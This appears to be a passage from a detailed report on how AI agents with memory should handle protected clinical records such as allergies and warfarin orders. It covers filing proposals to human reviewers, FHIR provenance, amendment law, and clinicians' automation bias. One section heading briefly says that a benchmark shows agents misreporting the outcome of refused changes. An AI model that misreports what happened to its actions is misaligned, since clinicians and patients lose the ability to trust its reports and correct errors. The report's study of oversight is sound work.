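Maria's March remark would stay on the append-only list permanently, but the drug check reads the coded state, which a model writes. After her June remark, the model might treat the allergy as resolved and leave it out of the next version. The check would then find no conflict with amoxicillin. Once someone noticed the error, they could easily correct it from her original words on the list.

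The check also depends on the model choosing the right labels. If it gave amoxicillin the class "antibiotic" and the allergy the class "penicillin", the comparison would miss the conflict every time. The model writes the checks too, and Li warns that "correct computation is not correct logic". A safer version for health data would take the drug classes from a maintained drug database and the allergies from the patient's chart.

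### Designs that read allergies from the chart

Amigo, a company that makes software for building agents, already separates clinical facts from conversation. According to the *Memory* page of its product documentation, ordinary software copies current conditions, medications and allergies from connected records into a "clinical state". The software may shorten long lists of conditions and medications, marking any list it shortens, but it never shortens the allergy list.

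What Maria says in conversation goes into a separate store of observations. A model uses these to write a summary of her. Customers can add their own categories of memory, but these can't become part of the clinical state. If the connected records and the model's memory both have a value for the same key (the name of a stored item), the value from the records takes precedence.

Maria's June remark therefore can't remove an allergy that her chart lists. The ranking may still miss some conflicts, because it only compares values under the same key. A sentence about penicillin in the summary would probably have a different key from the allergy list, so the model would receive both and have to resolve the conflict itself.

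If the chart doesn't list the allergy, her March remark stays an observation, and the documentation describes no step that passes it to the clinic. Amigo gives no test results for any of this. It presents its fuller rules for corrections, such as withdrawing every summary that relied on a corrected record, as a proposed design, not a current feature.

Pugh and colleagues, who work at the health technology company Verily, built a design that looks for such disagreements. The agent gets a read-only set of FHIR records and keeps the patient's own account in a separate memory. Whenever that account changes, a model compares the new note with the records and gives it one of four labels:

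| Label | Example from Maria's care |
|---|---|
| Agreement | She mentions her penicillin allergy, and the chart lists it |
| Contradiction | She says she is no longer allergic, but the chart lists an active allergy |
| Gap | She mentions the allergy, but the chart doesn't list it |
| No clinical relevance | She wants to walk 8,000 steps a day |

The model also rates how serious each disagreement is, flags any immediate danger and lists the FHIR records involved. It is instructed to trust an old medication list less than a recent one, but to treat an allergy as authoritative whatever its age. If the agent had recorded Maria's June remark as "no longer allergic to penicillin", the model might label it a contradiction. That would be a false alarm, but the allergy would stay in the chart.

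Pugh and colleagues tested the design on 26 patients and 675 sessions, mixing real text messages between patients and health coaches with invented clinical scenarios. When the comparison step received correct notes, it found 84.4% of the planted disagreements and 86.7% of the safety-critical ones. It did worse with notes that the agent had extracted from the conversations itself, a loss that the researchers put at 13.6% and attribute to clinical details missing from the notes.

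About one in seven of the most dangerous disagreements therefore went unnoticed even with correct notes. The tests used GPT-4o, so a current model may do better. A model also labeled which invented disagreements were dangerous, and clinicians did not review the labels. Pugh and colleagues did not test the next step, such as asking the patient or alerting her doctor, and leave it to whoever deploys the agent.

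### Checking facts before storage and undoing them afterwards

Few designs check a fact before the agent relies on it. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, and only 87 with validating it. Most of those 87 validate only indirectly, by filtering what the agent retrieves later. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate". Without it, an agent that misreads Maria's June remark can store the error and use it in July.

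Repair is even rarer. Only 27 of the works offer any form of rollback (a way to undo the effects of a bad entry), and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. The 27 cover three different abilities: restoring a stored value, such as Maria's allergy; undoing a half-finished task, such as a refill request; and, hardest of the three, reversing an effect outside the software, such as a payment already made.

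Ding and colleagues present these counts as estimates for the works they selected, not as a census. But they searched specifically for work on rollback, permissions and deletion, so the low counts are unlikely to be the result of searching for the wrong topics.

They also ran a small experiment on why memory systems fail at these tasks. In nine scenarios, each system had to meet 15 obligations, such as noticing that a permission had ended or recording a conflict. Three systems that stored the full text of events each met seven. Two that stored short extracted facts, one of them a local setup of Mem0, met four and three. The extraction turned structured events into plain sentences and dropped details such as how far to trust the source. A reference program with explicit fields for those details met all 15. The memory systems ran on a small model, and the experiment doesn't show how Mem0 would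 perform with such fields added. Still, it supports PIA's choice of typed records over plain sentences.

An agent's notes can also become wrong when the chart changes. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a pharmacy record. The pharmacy later withdraws the record because it was misfiled, but the assistant's summary still includes the drug. Chu used data from intensive care patients to compare two remedies, repairing the memory and rereading the current records.

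In one experiment, Chu changed the strength of one prescription for each of 13 patients. Both small models he tested gave the new strength for all 13 when they reread the records, but for only eight or nine when they used rebuilt or repaired memory. The new strength was in the memory each time, but the models left it out of their answers. None of the four main tests in a follow-up experiment reached statistical significance, so it isn't certain that rereading is more accurate.

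The evidence on token use is clearer (tokens are the units of text that a model processes). On short records from new patients, a memory with targeted repairs used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens in total than rereading everything once it had been used 2 to 14 times, but rereading only the relevant sources used the fewest at every length. An agent with access to Maria's chart could therefore look up her allergies and warfarin order each time it needs them, instead of keeping a copy that might become outdated.

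### What happens when memory and chart disagree

The five designs would handle Maria's allergy as follows:

| Design | Where the allergy is | What can change it | Who confirms a change | If the clinic's chart disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthJev | A profile built from conversation | The agent | Nobody | The agent uses its profile |
| PIA | A typed record with a quotation | The agent or the user | Nobody, though the user can correct it | The agent uses its record, and the quotation shows the source |
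| User as Code | An append-only list and a coded state | The list only grows; a model rewrites the state | Nobody | The agent uses its own state |
| Amigo | A copy of the connected records | A change in those records | Whoever maintains the records | The chart outranks memory under the same key |
| Pugh and colleagues | Read-only FHIR records, with the patient's account kept apart | A change in the chart | Whoever maintains the chart | The software flags the disagreement |

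The Amigo and Verily designs implement the split between read-only records and editable state for stored facts, because nothing Maria says can alter the allergy her agent reads from the chart. Neither includes a full process for sending a proposal to a reviewer. The other three designs only approximate the split. HealthJev locks its safety rules but not the allergy, PIA restricts what a model may infer, and User as Code preserves the history but leaves the current state editable.

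In these three designs, the agent learns about a user mainly from what she says, and none of them describes routinely checking this against a clinic's chart. That is understandable for people who have no connected records. But the agent would miss any dose change in the chart that the user never mentioned.

If the agent always prefers the chart, it could miss an allergy that Maria knows about but her clinic never recorded. For allergies, the agent can follow whichever source is more cautious. If either her chart or her own account lists a penicillin allergy, it should warn her about amoxicillin until a clinician has settled the question. The warning could delay a useful drug, but that is usually a smaller risk than anaphylaxis. When the two sources give different warfarin doses, neither dose is the cautious choice, so the agent has to tell Maria about the difference and leave the decision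 to her clinic.

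## How does a protected record get changed?

When an agent tries to edit Maria's allergy or her warfarin order, the gateway refuses and turns the edit into a proposal. A person then has to decide, and the decision has to reach everyone who relies on the old value. Health services already have roles, forms and legal rights for such corrections, and FHIR has fields for most of the steps:

| Step | What happens | FHIR part that carries it |
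|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | The agent files the old value, the new value, the source and the reason | A MedicationRequest with the intent "proposal", or a correction request made of a Communication and a Task |
| 2. Checks | Software and staff check who is asking, which patient it concerns and what evidence there is | The version number of the current record, and links to supporting entries |
| 3. Routing | The request goes to a reviewer with authority over the item | The owner of the Task |
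| 4. Decision | The reviewer accepts, edits or rejects the request | The status of the Task and, for a drug, a new MedicationRequest with the intent "order" |
| 5. New version | The EHR stores the new value and keeps the old one | Version history |
| 6. Notice | Staff and software tell the patient, the pharmacy and others who hold copies | Communication |
| 7. Reversal | A reviewer can bring back the earlier value | A further version |

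Two more record types, Provenance and AuditEvent, document who did what along the way.

### What the agent files

FHIR medication requests have a field called intent that separates suggestions from instructions. HL7's *Medication request intent* defines a "proposal" as a suggestion, by someone or something, that doesn't authorize anyone to act. A "plan" expresses an intention to make it happen but doesn't authorize action either. An "order" does. Maria's agent can therefore propose 4 mg of warfarin, but only her doctor can create the order, which then points back to the proposal.

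Proposals and orders have the same record type, so a program that lists Maria's medications without reading the intent field could display the proposed 4 mg as a real prescription. An access scope that lets an agent create medication requests would normally also let it create orders, so it is safer for the gateway to file the proposal and set the intent itself.

An allergy record has no intent field, but a request to change one can follow HL7's *Patient Request for Corrections Implementation Guide*. HL7 published the first edition for trial use in July 2025 (Laakso, 2025, *STU Publication of HL7 FHIR® Implementation Guide*). The patient's app sends a Communication that describes the error. The clinic's system can then create a Task with a status such as queued, in review, waiting for information, accepted, partly accepted or denied.

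The guide opens with a story by Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, that shows why patients need to see the status of a correction request. A woman with lung cancer finds that her chart wrongly lists a heart condition and a smoking habit. She faxes a correction, then writes it out again at the front desk a month later. Months after that, the errors are still there, and her doctors hesitate over new drugs because of the listed heart condition. She has no way to see whether anyone has read her request.

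The Task is optional, but without one the patient gets messages and no status for the request. This edition of the guide also has no automatic notifications, so an app has to check the clinic's server repeatedly for updates. An agent can do that reliably, which is a small advantage over a fax. HL7 expects a person to evaluate each request and make any change to the record.

The content of the proposal affects how quickly a reviewer can decide. For Maria's warfarin it could look like this:

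```
Patient:          Maria
Current value:    warfarin 5 mg daily (active order, version 7)
Requested value:  warfarin 4 mg daily
Source:           Maria, message of Tuesday 14:10
Her words:        "My doctor cut my warfarin to 4 mg yesterday."
Reason:           patient and chart disagree
Missing:          written instruction; tablet strength at home
Next dose due:    Wednesday 8:00
```

The "missing" line follows a suggestion in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial by hospital pharmacists in Costa Rica (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026). They want a system to disclose the data and assumptions behind any medication recommendation and to name missing facts that could change it. If a critical fact is missing, they think the system should ask a question instead of making a recommendation. Maria's agent is reporting the 4 mg she mentioned,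 not recommending it, and the proposal should make that obvious because a reviewer might otherwise take the number for the result of a dose calculation.

### Maria's warfarin dose, hour by hour

On Monday, a blood test shows that Maria's blood is clotting too slowly. Her doctor phones her that evening and lowers her daily dose from 5 mg to 4 mg. He means to update the order the next day but forgets. On Tuesday morning, her reminder still shows 5 mg.

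| Time | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:10 | Maria | Tells her agent that her doctor cut the dose to 4 mg |
| 14:11 | Agent | Reads the order, finds 5 mg and tells Maria that the two doses disagree |
| 14:14 | Agent and gateway | File the proposal, hold the dose in the reminder text and alert the clinic |
| 14:40 | Nurse | Calls Maria at the number in her chart, confirms her identity, and asks what the doctor said, what she took that morning and which tablets she has |
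| 15:10 | Pharmacist | Finds Monday's test result, checks Maria's other drugs and sees no objection to 4 mg |
| 15:40 | Doctor | Confirms the phone call, signs an order for 4 mg and stops the order for 5 mg |
| 15:41 | EHR | Keeps both orders, sends the new one to the pharmacy and supplies the new dose for the reminder |
| 15:45 | Agent | Reads the order again and tells Maria that the clinic has confirmed 4 mg |
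| Wednesday 8:00 | Reminder software | Sends "Take warfarin 4 mg" |

The agent immediately flags the conflict to Maria, contacts the clinic, and holds the reminder text, all without anyone's approval. It can't write "4 mg" into the reminder, because that would show her an unreviewed dose. Leaving "5 mg" there could lead her to take too much, and cancelling the reminder could lead her to take nothing, which raises the risk of a clot. The clinic can solve this by approving in advance one fixed text that doesn't state a dose, for the gateway to use whenever a dose is in dispute. It might read: "Your warfarin is due. Your clinic is checking the dose. If you haven't heard from them, call before you take it."

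Everything that depends on the true dose has to wait for the doctor, including the order in the chart, the dose in the reminder, any refill, and any advice to Maria about which dose to take. If she asks, the agent should tell her that the chart lists 5 mg, that she reported 4 mg, and that the clinic can confirm which dose is right, then offer to connect her. It can store "reported 4 mg on Tuesday, unconfirmed" in its own notes.

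Maria was right, and the wait lasted 90 minutes, but at 14:11 the agent had no way to know whether her report was correct. Her doctor might have lowered the dose only until Friday, or told her to skip one tablet first. She might have been talking about a different drug. Somebody else might have been using her phone, which is why the nurse calls the number in the chart and not one from the message.

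The reviewer can also edit a proposal. If the doctor had told Maria to take 4 mg on weekdays and 5 mg at weekends, he would sign that schedule, and the agent's single dose would remain only in the history. Maria can't easily make a 4 mg dose from the 5 mg tablets she has at home, so the new order also requires the pharmacy to dispense another strength, which a silent edit to a reminder would miss.

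### The trail that a change leaves

A Provenance record describes how one version of a record came about. HL7's *Resource Provenance* recommends a separate record for each activity, so the agent's proposal and the doctor's order would each have one. In simplified form, with field names from the fifth release of FHIR:

| Field | For the proposal | For the new order |
|---|---|---|
| target (what the activity produced) | The proposal for 4 mg | The order for 4 mg |
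| who | The AI agent, listed as a device | The doctor |
| onBehalfOf | Maria | Empty |
| recorded | Tuesday 14:14 | Tuesday 15:40 |
| basedOn | Empty | The agent's proposal |
| entity (what went into it) | Maria's message, as "source" | The order for 5 mg, as "revision" |
| signature | None | The doctor's |

With this separation, an investigator can compare what the agent wrote with what the doctor authorized. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want the same distinction recorded for every AI drug recommendation, along with the time, the system version and the patient data available then. The basedOn field lets a clinic trace later which proposals someone acted on. It is new in the fifth release, so a clinic still using the fourth has to keep this link elsewhere, for example in the order itself.

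An AuditEvent overlaps with a Provenance record, but the program that starts a change prepares the Provenance record, while the server that receives the request often creates the AuditEvent as the change happens. If an agent's own software fills in the Provenance fields, the agent could mistakenly name Maria as the source of something she never said. The gateway can prevent some of these errors by filling in the fields itself and attaching her original message. The server's AuditEvent provides a second account that the agent didn't write.

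Roberts and Kowalczyk note that an agent acts faster than anyone can watch, so staff supervise it mainly through the record it leaves. Nearly all certified health software already logs who accessed which record and when. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that these logs must now show the whole sequence of events, which in Maria's case would be her message, the agent's reading of the order, the proposal, the held reminder and the decision. Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, propose that each time an agent opens a clinical record, the log should also link that access to a stated purpose, a nonhuman identity and a responsible person or organization. Their proposal concerns supervised trials of medical AI, but a clinic could apply it to everyday use.

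A change is reversible only if the old value still exists. FHIR does not require every server to keep earlier versions, so a clinic should check that its own does. Suppose the laboratory discovers on Thursday that it mixed up two samples and that Maria's clotting was normal on Monday. Her doctor then signs a new order for 5 mg. The EHR should not delete the order for 4 mg, because Maria took that dose on Wednesday and Thursday, and whoever interprets her next blood test needs to know that. The pharmacy and everyone else who received the first change must also receive the second. The agent can't restore 5 mg on its own, because a reversal is also a change to a protected record.

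### Urgent changes and missing reviewers

Some messages shouldn't wait in a queue. If Maria writes that she has taken three tablets by mistake or that her nose won't stop bleeding, the agent should direct her to emergency help first and file a report afterwards. A doctor who sees a dangerous order can stop it in the EHR at once, without a proposal.

In less urgent cases, the clinic has to decide how long a proposal may wait. The deadline should depend on when the disputed value will next affect the patient. Maria's next tablet is due at 8:00 on Wednesday, so her proposal could go to the clinic's nurses first, to the covering doctor after two hours, and to the on-call service at 18:00. Proposals should go to a role, such as "today's anticoagulation nurse", because a named doctor may be on vacation. An unanswered proposal must never count as accepted. If nobody answers by the last deadline,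 the order stays as it is, the reminder keeps its neutral text, and the agent tells Maria to phone.

Proposals also expire, most simply because the record has changed. If the doctor remembers at 14:30 and enters 4 mg himself, the agent's proposal refers to an order that is no longer active, and the gateway should close the proposal. Proposals also expire with age, since a dose that Maria reported in March is poor evidence in June. HL7's correction guide has 11 detailed statuses for a request, including one for a request the patient withdraws but none for a request that ran out of time, so a clinic would have to add its own.

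When a proposal expires without a decision, the conflict behind it remains, so the agent should keep it visible and file again with fresh data. After a rejection, the agent should file again only if it has new evidence, because a tired reviewer might eventually accept the same request if it were resubmitted every morning.

### Why adding a warning is easier than removing one

Suppose Maria had no allergy on record and told her agent that penicillin once made her throat swell. If that report waited three days for a reviewer, a doctor could prescribe amoxicillin in the meantime. The clinic can avoid this by giving narrow standing approval for the EHR to display such reports immediately, clearly labeled as unconfirmed. This doesn't change anything a clinician has entered.

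FHIR's verification status has a suitable label, "unconfirmed". HL7's *AllergyIntolerance Verification Status* also includes "presumed", a stronger label for when the clinical information makes a reaction highly likely. HL7 requires objective verification for "confirmed", such as a test, a repeated exposure or an observed reaction. Maria's word alone would not be enough, so the physician who confirmed her penicillin allergy in 2019 presumably had other evidence, such as hospital notes.

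Prescribing software can still warn about an unconfirmed allergy and show how uncertain it is, because an entry can be active and unconfirmed at the same time. The European patient summary format from HL7 Europe requires a clinical status, such as "active", for every allergy except those entered in error.

The difference between adding and removing comes from the unequal harm of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that an allergy is real, H the harm if a real allergy is missing from the list, and C the harm if a false one is on it. Showing the warning does less expected harm than hiding it when

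p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a missing warning does 99 times as much harm as a false one, the threshold for showing the warning is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. The ratio is invented, but it shows how one threshold can justify different standards of evidence for adding and removing a warning. Almost any credible report of a swollen throat puts the probability of an allergy above 1%, so the warning should appear. To remove it, a clinician needs evidence that brings the probability below 1%. About nine in ten people with a recorded penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when specialists test them, but that still leaves a 10% probability of a real allergy, well above the threshold. Getting below it usually takes a test, and Maria's remark that she "hadn't had any trouble" for years is far too weak.

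Removal can also mean several different things, and the reviewer has to choose among them:

| New status | What it states about the allergy | What could justify it for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | She is no longer at risk | A clinician's documented assessment |
| Resolved | Reassessment after a test or a new exposure found no remaining allergy | A negative test by an allergy specialist |
| Refuted | Clinicians have enough certainty to set the entry aside, with or without a test | Old hospital notes showing that another drug caused the reaction |
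| Entered in error | The entry was never valid | Proof that the allergy belongs to her sister |

The last two definitions come from HL7. An agent can collect the evidence and suggest a status, but choosing between "resolved" and "refuted" is a medical judgment about what happened to Maria.

The threshold rises when a false warning is more harmful, as with the aspirin allergy that a scribe invented for a patient with chest pain. If a missing warning is only three times as harmful as a false one, the threshold rises to 25%. Unconfirmed entries also accumulate if nobody follows up on them, and doctors who see too many doubtful warnings may start to ignore them. Each unconfirmed entry should therefore have a date by which a clinician confirms or removes it.

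### Who reviews which change

Hospitals already have a process for resolving disagreements about medicines, called medication reconciliation. When a patient is admitted, moves to another ward or goes home, a staff member lists the medicines she actually takes, preferably using at least two sources, such as the patient and her pharmacy, then compares the list with the current orders and notes every difference. A prescriber decides which differences are intentional and corrects the others. The patient and her next clinician then get the new list.

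An agent could do much of the first half. It can ask Maria what she takes, read the orders and list the differences at any time, without waiting for a hospital stay. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues count support for reconciliation among the lower-risk uses of AI, along with summarizing medication histories and spotting possible duplicates. Their framework requires approval from both a pharmacist and a prescriber to start a treatment, adjust a dose, substitute a drug or stop one. They add that an AI system should never start, stop or substantially change certain drugs on its own, including anticoagulants such as warfarin. They present the framework as a proposal not yet tested in practice.

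Reconciliation also needs to clearly separate reviewing a list from changing it. The nurses in Columbus who cancelled orders by clicking "complete" had only meant to review them.

The following division would suit many clinics, although the law on who may prescribe or alter an order differs between countries and American states:

| Person | Can decide alone | Can supply or check | Has to pass on |
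|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Emergency contact, delivery address, preferences | What she takes, past reactions, her wishes | Changes to orders and to confirmed allergies |
| Carer | What the patient or the law has authorized | What the patient took, symptoms, missed doses | Everything else |
| Nurse | A new weight or a newly reported allergy, if clinic policy allows | Identity, the patient's account, tablets at home | Dose changes, removal of an allergy |
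| Pharmacist | Changes that local law or a written agreement permits | Interactions, duplicates, dispensing history, test results | Other changes to an order |
| Physician or other prescriber | Orders, diagnoses, the status of an allergy | The reason for the change | Difficult allergy questions, to a specialist |

In HL7's example cases for its correction guide, a medical records professional is the most likely reviewer of a request and consults clinicians as needed. This works for correcting a wrong birth date, but a proposed change involving warfarin should go straight to clinical staff.

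Reviewers should read the whole order, not just the number that changed. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite a test of MIRA, an agent that prescribes in a simulated EHR. The least accurate part of its prescriptions was the route, which is how the patient takes the drug, such as by mouth or by injection. How well people catch such errors under time pressure is a separate question.

Carers pose a particular problem for record-keeping. Suppose Maria's daughter uses an agent to manage Maria's medicines. The fourth release of FHIR allowed a Provenance record to name a relative as the person an agent acted for. The fifth release removed that option, and HL7's draft of the sixth restores it. A clinic on the fifth release can still list the daughter as a participant in her own right, but it can't use the usual field to record that the agent was working for her.

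### The right to amend in the United States

The HIPAA Privacy Rule gives patients a right to have a health provider or health plan amend the records it uses to make decisions about them (*Amendment of protected health information*, 2020, Code of Federal Regulations, title 45, section 164.526). The provider or plan may require patients to make the request in writing and give a reason, if it has told them so in advance. An agent can help Maria write the request and explain her reason.

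The organization has 60 days to act. It may extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it gives her the reasons and a completion date in writing within the first 60. It may deny the request on four grounds:

- It didn't create the information, unless the patient gives a reasonable basis to believe that the originator is no longer available to act.
- The information isn't part of the records that the right covers.
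- The patient has no right to inspect the information.
- The information is already accurate and complete.

The first ground shows why an agent has to find the system of record. If Maria's pharmacy copied an incorrect allergy from her clinic's records, the pharmacy can refuse to amend it, and the request should go to the clinic instead. If she asked the clinic to delete her penicillin allergy without new evidence, it could probably refuse on the fourth ground.

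If the clinic accepts a request, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment, which fits the practice of keeping the old version. It must tell Maria and, with her agreement, make reasonable efforts to inform the people she names. The duty also covers anyone who might rely on the old information to her detriment, if the clinic knows they have it. Another provider or health plan that receives the notice must amend its own copy. In Maria's case, those notified could include the pharmacy and the specialist who received a referral letter.

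If the clinic denies Maria's request, it must explain in plain language why, how she can complain, and that she has the right to file a written statement of disagreement. The clinic may write a rebuttal to her statement, but must send her a copy. It then links the request, the denial, the statement and any rebuttal to the disputed record, and must include them or an accurate summary whenever it later discloses that record. If she files no statement, she can still ask the clinic to send her request and its denial with future disclosures. A doctor who later receives the record can see that Maria disputes the allergy, but the warning stays in force.

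These deadlines are much too slow for clinical use. If the clinic took the full 60 days to correct the warfarin dose in Maria's record, she could take 1 mg too much every day for two months. The right to amend is better suited to old errors, such as the smoking habit in Cordovano's story, and to cases where a clinic ignores or rejects a request. It doesn't apply to notes kept by a consumer chatbot that HIPAA doesn't cover.

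The Department of Health and Human Services issued changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026, so clinics should check the current wording of section 164.526. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists several of the changes, including free transfers to personal health apps and a 15-day deadline for giving patients access to their records. Patients and their agents will probably find more errors once they receive records sooner.

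### The European rules

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which the European Union adopted in February 2025, comes closer to the design for AI agents. Article 5 lets patients or their representatives add information to the patient's EHR, but patients must not be able to directly alter what health professionals entered. The system must also clearly distinguish the added information from the rest of the record. The reason, according to a recital in the preamble, is that patients' entries may be less reliable and don't have the same clinical or legal value.

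Under Article 6 of the European Health Data Space Regulation, patients must have an easy way to request online that a clinician's entry be corrected. Where appropriate, the organization responsible for the data must check the request with a relevant health professional. The request falls under the EU's general data protection law, which normally allows one month for an answer and up to two more for complex or numerous requests.

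Under Article 4, a patient can authorize other people to access her data and can limit that access to a set time or purpose. They must be "natural persons", so Maria could appoint her daughter but not an AI agent. An agent might instead work as an application linked to the official access service, since Article 5 lets patients insert information through such applications. Article 5 doesn't mention agents, and regulators may add conditions. In any case, an agent acting through Maria's access should have no more power over her doctor's entries than she has.

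The regulation applies in general from March 26, 2027, but the rules on patients' rights start later and in two stages:

| Date | Data covered | Examples from Maria's records |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2029 | Patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines | Her penicillin allergy and her warfarin order |
| March 26, 2031 | Test results, medical images and discharge reports | Her clotting tests |

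Agents on the clinic's side face a different requirement under Article 13. Whenever someone registers or updates data in these categories, the EHR must identify the responsible health professional and provider, and the time. An entry that names only "AI agent" would not seem to satisfy this. Naming a doctor who never saw the change might satisfy the wording, but it would misstate who made the decision.

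## Do reviewers catch errors, and do agents report refused changes truthfully?

A proposal protects Maria only if the reviewer notices when it is wrong and the agent truthfully reports what happened to it. Software can't guarantee either. Experiments and one well-documented case from England show how reviewers miss errors, and a benchmark from October 2026 shows how agents misreport outcomes.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

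Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported for Fortune that a healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found AI-generated summaries in his notes.

The man then requested his full record. The entry that introduced the diabetes had a label naming Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming documents. The entry dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain, shortness of breath, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses, none of which applied to him. It named the hospital as "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

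Dr. Matthew Noble, who answered for the National Health Service (NHS), told Fortune that the practice makes limited use of supervised AI and that this was a "one-off case of human error". He said the staff member who checks the summaries had spotted the mistake and was correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version instead. He added that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before it is filed. Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions, so the company has not explained how its tool produced the text. Another NHS employee told Fortune that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

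If Noble's account is right, the reviewer caught the error, but the false diagnosis entered the record because the AI's draft could still be saved. Software could make this mistake less likely by discarding the draft as soon as a reviewer starts to correct it. It could also check the sender against a list of real hospitals, which would have stopped this document before anyone had to read it.

The patient was fortunate that the false diagnosis apparently triggered a letter. A wrongly retired allergy would not have produced one.

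### How often clinicians accept wrong AI output

Researchers have measured how often reviewers miss errors by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

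The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Half of the recommendations they received were correct, so the effect on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger than these average differences.

Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced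 readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A reviewer of an agent's proposals would also see many correct ones before the first error.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether visible sources help. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after reading an AI's answer with its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

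In 48 of the decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

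The same danger arises in Maria's case. Her agent proposes to mark her penicillin allergy as inactive and attaches her exact words, that she hasn't had any trouble with penicillin for years. A hurried reviewer could easily read the quotation as support for the change.

The experiment closest to checking a proposed value against a current one is reported in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). Thirty American pharmacists compared images of the correct pill with images of the contents of a filled bottle. Each judged 100 pairs alone and 100 with advice from an AI. Working alone, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs. When the AI correctly advised them to reject a drug, they rejected at least 91.8%.

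When the AI wrongly approved a drug without showing its confidence, the pharmacists rejected the drug only 76.7% of the time. When the AI showed its confidence, they rejected the drug 83.3% of the time. But each of the 15 pharmacists in a group saw only two such cases, so these rates represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. That difference is much too small to show that the confidence display helped with this kind of error.

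None of these experiments had clinicians review changes to a patient's chart. Evidence from ordinary clinics is also scarce. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes in use have focused on documentation time and the burden on clinicians, and have not measured whether clinicians catch errors in the notes they sign.

### The allergy alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribers already review many drug allergy alerts, and they override most of them. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted every such alert at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Prescribers received 101,492 alerts for 9,111 patients and overrode 98.9% of them. An earlier review of allergy alert systems found override rates between 44% and 97%.

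Many of these overrides were probably correct. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, while the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review, also reports override rates above 90% in hospitals and says that prescribers judged most overrides appropriate.

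Prescribers in Birmingham overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost as often as they overrode other alerts. Of the overridden alerts, 1,942 listed anaphylaxis as the reaction. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. A correct allergy entry therefore protects Maria only if her doctor reads the alert.

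A queue of proposals could produce a similar habit, except that the habitual click would be "accept", because most proposals would be correct.

The alerts also show that overrides seldom lead to corrections. Prescribers gave "Allergy information not correct" as the reason only 469 times. An agent could help by finding patients who have tolerated a drug since the allergy was recorded and proposing that a clinician reassess the entry. Letting the software downgrade the allergy on its own would be a much bigger step, and *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* treats whether to permit it as a question of governance as much as technology.

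### One wrong proposal in 200

In the invented health system described earlier, the agent makes 100,000 updates to medications and allergies a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If every update becomes a proposal, reviewers see 99,500 correct proposals and 500 wrong ones, or 199 correct for each wrong one. A reviewer who handles 100 a day would see an error about once every two days.

The number of wrong entries that still reach the record is:

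errors left = wrong proposals × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

| Review | Share of errors caught | Wrong entries left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0% | 500 |
| One reviewer, at the rate of pharmacists whose AI wrongly approved the drug | 76.7% | 117 |
| One reviewer who catches four in five | 80% | 100 |
| One reviewer, at the rate of pharmacists working alone | 81.2% | 94 |
| Two reviewers at 80% each, whose misses are unrelated | 96% | 20 |
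| Two reviewers at 80% each, who miss the same errors | 80% | 100 |

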